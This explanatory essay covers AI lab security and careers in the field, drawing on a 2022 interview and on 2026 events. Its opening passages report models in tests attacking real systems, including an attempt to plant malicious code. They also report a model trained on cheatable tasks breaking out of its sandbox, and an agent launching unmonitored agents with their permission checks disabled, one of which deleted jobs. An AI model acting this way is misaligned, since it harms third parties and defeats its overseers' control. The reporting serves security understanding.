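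In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found such behaviour far more often, but it had deliberately given the models internet access, again without the usual safeguards. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two. The most serious case was an attempt to slip malicious code into a free software project.

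Anthropic blamed both its security and its models. Its security had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models had been reckless, and may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. The false statement about internet access had given them a reason to think everything was simulated, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model what it must not do ("You should not access the internet") and to avoid claims about its surroundings that may be false.

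Anthropic suspects that some of the recklessness came from training. Models learn by earning rewards for completing tasks, and if a task is badly designed, a model can earn the reward by cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that such training can make a model dangerous, but not that it caused the July break-ins. Anthropic calls that connection a hypothesis.

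An accident inside Anthropic fits DasSarma's comparison with an untrusted employee even better. A staff member gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, and the company learned of them only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

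Companies can therefore increasingly use the same measures to keep thieves out and models in. Blocking a cluster's outgoing traffic by default makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights out and for a model to attack somebody else's computer. The tests that went wrong lacked this protection, partly because they ran on other companies' machines. Anthropic writes that its own security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

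### Whether AI has made security better

DasSarma told Wiblin that machine learning would probably improve security, though she called the question a hard one. Companies such as Apple already used it in their security work, and she expected researchers to benefit from better models. She hoped models would help programmers prove software correct, which could remove whole classes of flaws. She called the contest "Spy vs. Spy" and expected some difficulties along the way.

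Four years later the attackers seem to be ahead. In a July 2026 working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judges that models are very effective at finding and exploiting flaws, and that progress in using them to secure software has been more limited. ekr concludes that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Anthropic (2026) reaches a similar view in a September report on people who misused Claude for hacking, writing that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals. Its cases show that some individuals can now do what once took a team, but not how common such attacks are, because Anthropic sees only the attackers who use its models and get caught.

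RAND sorted attackers by their resources and scored what each class could do in 2024, but warned that the scores might change. If a model gives a criminal group some of the skills of an intelligence agency, a company needs a higher level on RAND's scale to stop the same criminals. A company that keeps all its security promises could therefore still become easier to steal from.

Defenders have the same tools and can sometimes use them first. Anthropic has its models look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. It also held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that secure critical software. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the opinion that open models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5, which is hard to reconcile with Barry's estimate that open models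 are six to seven months behind in hacking.

Counting the flaws that AI finds would not show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because the count goes up when people search harder, even if the software is no worse. When a defender finds a flaw, people are safer only after the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it, whereas an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it. Public counts of attacks are too low, because they leave out attacks that nobody detected and those that victims or governments kept secret.

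DasSarma had also worried that models would let many more people publish code without thinking about security. That would add new flaws while defenders were still fixing the old ones. Her forecast could still prove right in the long run, since a flaw stays fixed once everyone has installed the repair, and software that has already been searched for flaws should have fewer left. But AI companies have to protect their weights in the meantime.

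## Security work as a career for reducing AI risk

### A seller's market

AI companies can't put these defences in place without skilled people, who have been hard to find. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky co-founded, started looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it supports. In 2019 two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, wrote that the search had so far failed, and suggested that people who wanted to prevent global catastrophes should consider learning information security.

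Their case for security work in AI was close to the one DasSarma later made for guarding model weights. They also made a case for security work in biology, where researchers who look for gaps in a country's defences against disease may produce a list that a terrorist could use. They thought a security engineer does good by being better at the job than whoever would otherwise have had it, or by understanding the dangers better. For example, someone who has thought about catastrophes for years might put more effort into defending against attacks by states. They did not claim that every recruit would make the world safer.

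Senior people in the field told Open Philanthropy that it was a "seller's market". The best candidates could run large teams at big technology companies for six or seven figures a year, while advising small nonprofits brought less prestige and didn't match any standard job title. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge the candidates, and was wary of telling a stranger where its grantees were vulnerable. An AI company has fewer of these problems, since it can pay well and offer interesting work. But Karnofsky, in the 80,000 Hours compilation, describes demand for security people in general as "crazily out ahead of the supply".

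In 2022 Ladish and AI governance researcher Lennart Heim wrote a post about the large problems that information security might help solve, above all protecting AI companies from states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* reports that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people by February 2024 and was due to double soon after.

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated in 2019 that there was work for 3 to 15 security experts focused on catastrophic risks. They thought the number would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and could plausibly pass 75. If everyone on Anthropic's security team counts, that company alone probably passed 25 in about five years. 80,000 Hours made the field one of its priority careers in April 2023 and explained the decision in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).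 In March 2025, 91 of the 825 jobs on its job board (11%) were in security.

More recent figures come from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), an analysis of the AI safety and security jobs that the board listed between March 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 18.7% called for security skills. At six AI companies the share was 48.7% of 645 postings, ahead of software engineering at 39.2% and research at 37.1% (a job can call for more than one skill). A reader of the board who wants to work at one of these companies will therefore find more openings that call for security skills than for research skills. The share among all vacancies at these companies could be different, because 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks help with the problems it cares about.

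DasSarma thought several kinds of engineers were scarce. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said that many machine learning experiments are simple ideas that take "pretty ridiculous engineering efforts" to run, and that most people with the necessary skills did not work on AI safety. In *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a career mentor argues that people who are good at running computer systems can improve security without retraining as specialists, and worries about producing too many specialists.

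### What the jobs involve

In 2022 Anthropic mainly wanted to hire data engineers, infrastructure engineers and security engineers. Data engineers turn huge amounts of messy data into something a model can learn from. DasSarma looked for experience with Spark or Hadoop, which spread this work over many machines, but she would also have been happy with someone very good at sed, a small program for editing text.

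DasSarma led the infrastructure engineers, who build and run the clusters. She estimated that an AI chip cost about $24,000 at the time, and a chip wastes money whenever it has to wait for data or can't pass on its results. The engineers find whatever is holding the chips up, fix it and look for the next bottleneck. DasSarma described "arithmetic intensity" as a measure of this efficiency, but engineers normally use the term for the number of calculations a program does per byte it moves to or from memory, which helps determine whether a chip has to wait. She wanted strong programmers, preferably with experience of Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines and moves them when a machine fails.

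In security engineers, she valued experience with a large system but cared most about creative thinking. She did not require much machine learning knowledge for any of these jobs, since she thought a good software engineer could pick it up.

She also said that nobody can do infrastructure without thinking about security, and the two still overlap. Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer*, a job advertisement online in January 2026, lists duties that include designing secure clusters, limiting who can access which systems and running the services that enforce those limits. Anthropic offered $320,000 to $405,000 a year and suggested that applicants have at least five years of software engineering experience.

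### The fence post in the desert

DasSarma compared many security measures to a very tall fence post standing alone in a desert. However strong the post is, a traveller will walk around it. She said a good engineer tries to build an actual fence.

Wiblin brought up a recent theft of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The system checked signatures, but by DasSarma's account, the thieves got it to accept a false record that the check had succeeded, so they didn't need to defeat the signatures themselves. Wiblin also complained that his bank phones him to discuss his account and checks his identity without proving its own, even though a criminal could make the same call. The bank's staff are baffled when he objects.

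Compliance can encourage companies to build isolated defenses that attackers can go around. Many companies pay outside auditors for a SOC 2 report on whether they have suitable security procedures and follow them. DasSarma warned that a company can complete every required step and still be insecure, because attackers don't care about the steps. *Information security become a hacker not a consultant* describes the writer's year as a junior consultant on five projects at a large firm. The writer thought that some of the paperwork had helped clients but that the time would have been better spent on something else.

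An audit can still be useful if the standard behind it is good, though auditors can check only what the standard's writers thought to include. An organisation called Security Level 5, named after the top of RAND's scale, wants to write auditable standards for AI infrastructure that can withstand attacks by states. It offered $140,000 to $230,000 for someone to help, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Specialist, Redteaming, Auditing, and Compliance*.

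### How to get in

DasSarma told beginners to start with legal practice, such as Capture the Flag contests. The organisers build a system with deliberate weaknesses, and players break into each level to find a key to the next. She also suggested reading the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, and trying Metasploit, which she called a database of exploits, though it is also a toolkit for running them. Breaking into a stranger's website for practice is a crime even if it does no damage. A beginner can ask the owner for permission, but she expected few to agree.

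She next suggested building a service and releasing it to the public. Launching something teaches an engineer how many things people do that no test covered. She illustrated this with a joke in which a software tester walks into a bar and orders one beer, two beers and minus one beer, then the first real customer asks where the bathroom is and the bartender explodes. Cloud companies often give new users about $200 of free computing, which she said was enough to run interesting experiments for quite a while.

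She also recommended internships. A company like Google offers more mentoring than a startup, but it has already solved many of the hard problems, so an intern may only learn to use its tools. At a startup, an engineer has to build most things from scratch. She advised people to email researchers whose work interests them, since the worst a researcher can do is ignore the message. She got her own job through a friend at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, who heard that Anthropic needed help with infrastructure and suggested her.

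80,000 Hours' current career guide, *AI security*, encourages beginners less and recommends the field mainly to people with security experience. According to the guide, a security expert can learn enough about AI much more easily than an AI specialist can quickly become good at security. It advises beginners to become expert in one narrow area, join a research group or apply for a fellowship such as MATS. There are also short courses, such as the one in Singapore described in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Frontier AI Security, Training Program*.

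The guide describes the field as having far more junior than senior people, with the worst shortages in infrastructure security, hardware and the verification of agreements about AI. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* likewise finds that the work is limited mostly by a lack of experienced people. The figures on demand can therefore mislead a beginner. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training first on a top security team at a large technology company, or at an agency such as the NSA, which fits this shortage better than applying early to an AI company.

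AI tools have probably made it harder to get a first job in security, though the evidence is about tasks, not hiring. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos than in the whole previous year. Models can now do much of the bug-hunting that beginners used to learn from. People still have to decide which bug reports matter and check that fixes don't break anything else. Contests give little practice at this. Launching a service and keeping it running gives more, so DasSarma's advice to do that has probably aged best.

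### A cluster for safety researchers

Hofvarpnir Studios began with a graphics card that DasSarma's partner, Shauna, had bought mostly to play a video game. Friends who did safety research at universities were so short of computing power that they connected to her home computer to use it. DasSarma and Shauna thought an organisation ought to be providing this, so they founded one. They named it after a fictional company that builds an AI that improves itself out of control. DasSarma joked that anyone who tried to copy the story would at least find the name taken.

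The nonprofit bought machines and pooled chips that university labs already owned, which she said might be in use only half the time. It packaged each researcher's program in a container with the other software the program needed, so that it would run on any lab's machines. Scheduling software then sent each job to a suitable idle machine.

If ten researchers have one chip each and use it 20% of the time, a figure DasSarma gave as an example, eight chips are idle on average. A researcher with eight experiments that take a day each needs eight days on one chip, but could finish in about a day if the researchers shared their chips. Sharing helps least just before a conference deadline, when everybody wants the chips at once.

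In March 2022, the month of the interview, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir to build and run a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. The lab would share the cluster with researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. At the chip price DasSarma gave, the whole grant would have bought about 60 chips, with nothing left for servers, electricity or staff. She said training a large model took hundreds of millions of dollars.

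In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,587,634 over three years for Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. This time the money went to the university. The grant was about 1.8 times as large per year as the first, so the need that Hofvarpnir set out to meet remained.

### Whether safety-minded people should leave

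Some people who worry about AI object to this kind of work because chips and good engineering also help make models more capable. When Wiblin asked DasSarma whether her work might advance capabilities more than she wanted, she said there was a chance. Hofvarpnir tried to limit this risk by serving only people who worked entirely on safety and had published on it. Anthropic can't separate safety from capabilities work as easily, because its clusters also train the models it sells.

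DasSarma called her work "at worst a harm reduction measure". She had some sympathy for the view that large language models can never be made safe, but said she would do the same work even if that were true, because it gives people more time to develop other kinds of AI. The work gains time only if it delays a disaster by more than it speeds up progress, and she did not try to compare the two effects.

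She also expected an American ban on the research to drive out the safety researchers while others carried on. Similarly, she thought a company would become less careful if its careful employees left. She compared this to evaporative cooling, where the fastest molecules escape and the remaining liquid gets colder. Asked about a typical engineer doing non-safety work at OpenAI or DeepMind, she guessed that they made a catastrophe less likely, because their work helped concentrate AI in a few organisations that had promised to be responsible and could cooperate.

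Wiblin pointed out that companies can become less careful over time. Cooperation has also proved difficult, which is partly why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build self-improving models.

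A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on others to do the same. He addressed his open letter, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He writes that he played down the risks for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the dangers were remote and that others would deal with them in time.

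DasSarma clearly loved her job ("they give me all the computers I can eat," she said), so Bengio's experience is a reason to give less weight to her opinion that people like her reduce the risk, though it doesn't show that she is wrong. That depends on whether careful employees change what their companies do, and the departures of 2026 suggest that some of them had stopped believing they did.

The argument for leaving is weaker for people who guard the weights than for people who train the models. Nick Joseph's account of Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would train a model only once it could protect it, so a security engineer who solved that problem also allowed training to go ahead. Now that Anthropic has promised less, a lack of security staff is less likely to prevent a model from being trained and more likely to leave it poorly protected.

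80,000 Hours takes a similar approach on its job board, where it endorses the jobs it lists but not the employers. It thinks that people should almost never take a job that directly does a lot of harm, but that a harmless or useful job at a harmful organisation can be worth taking if it is significantly better than the alternatives. It also warns that such a job can change a person's values, which is close to what Bengio says happened to him.

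People who agree with Bengio can still work on security elsewhere. They might work at RAND on how to protect model weights, test models for the British government or build defences for AI companies at a startup. But somebody inside each company still has to install those defences, decide who gets access to the weights and respond to alarms.
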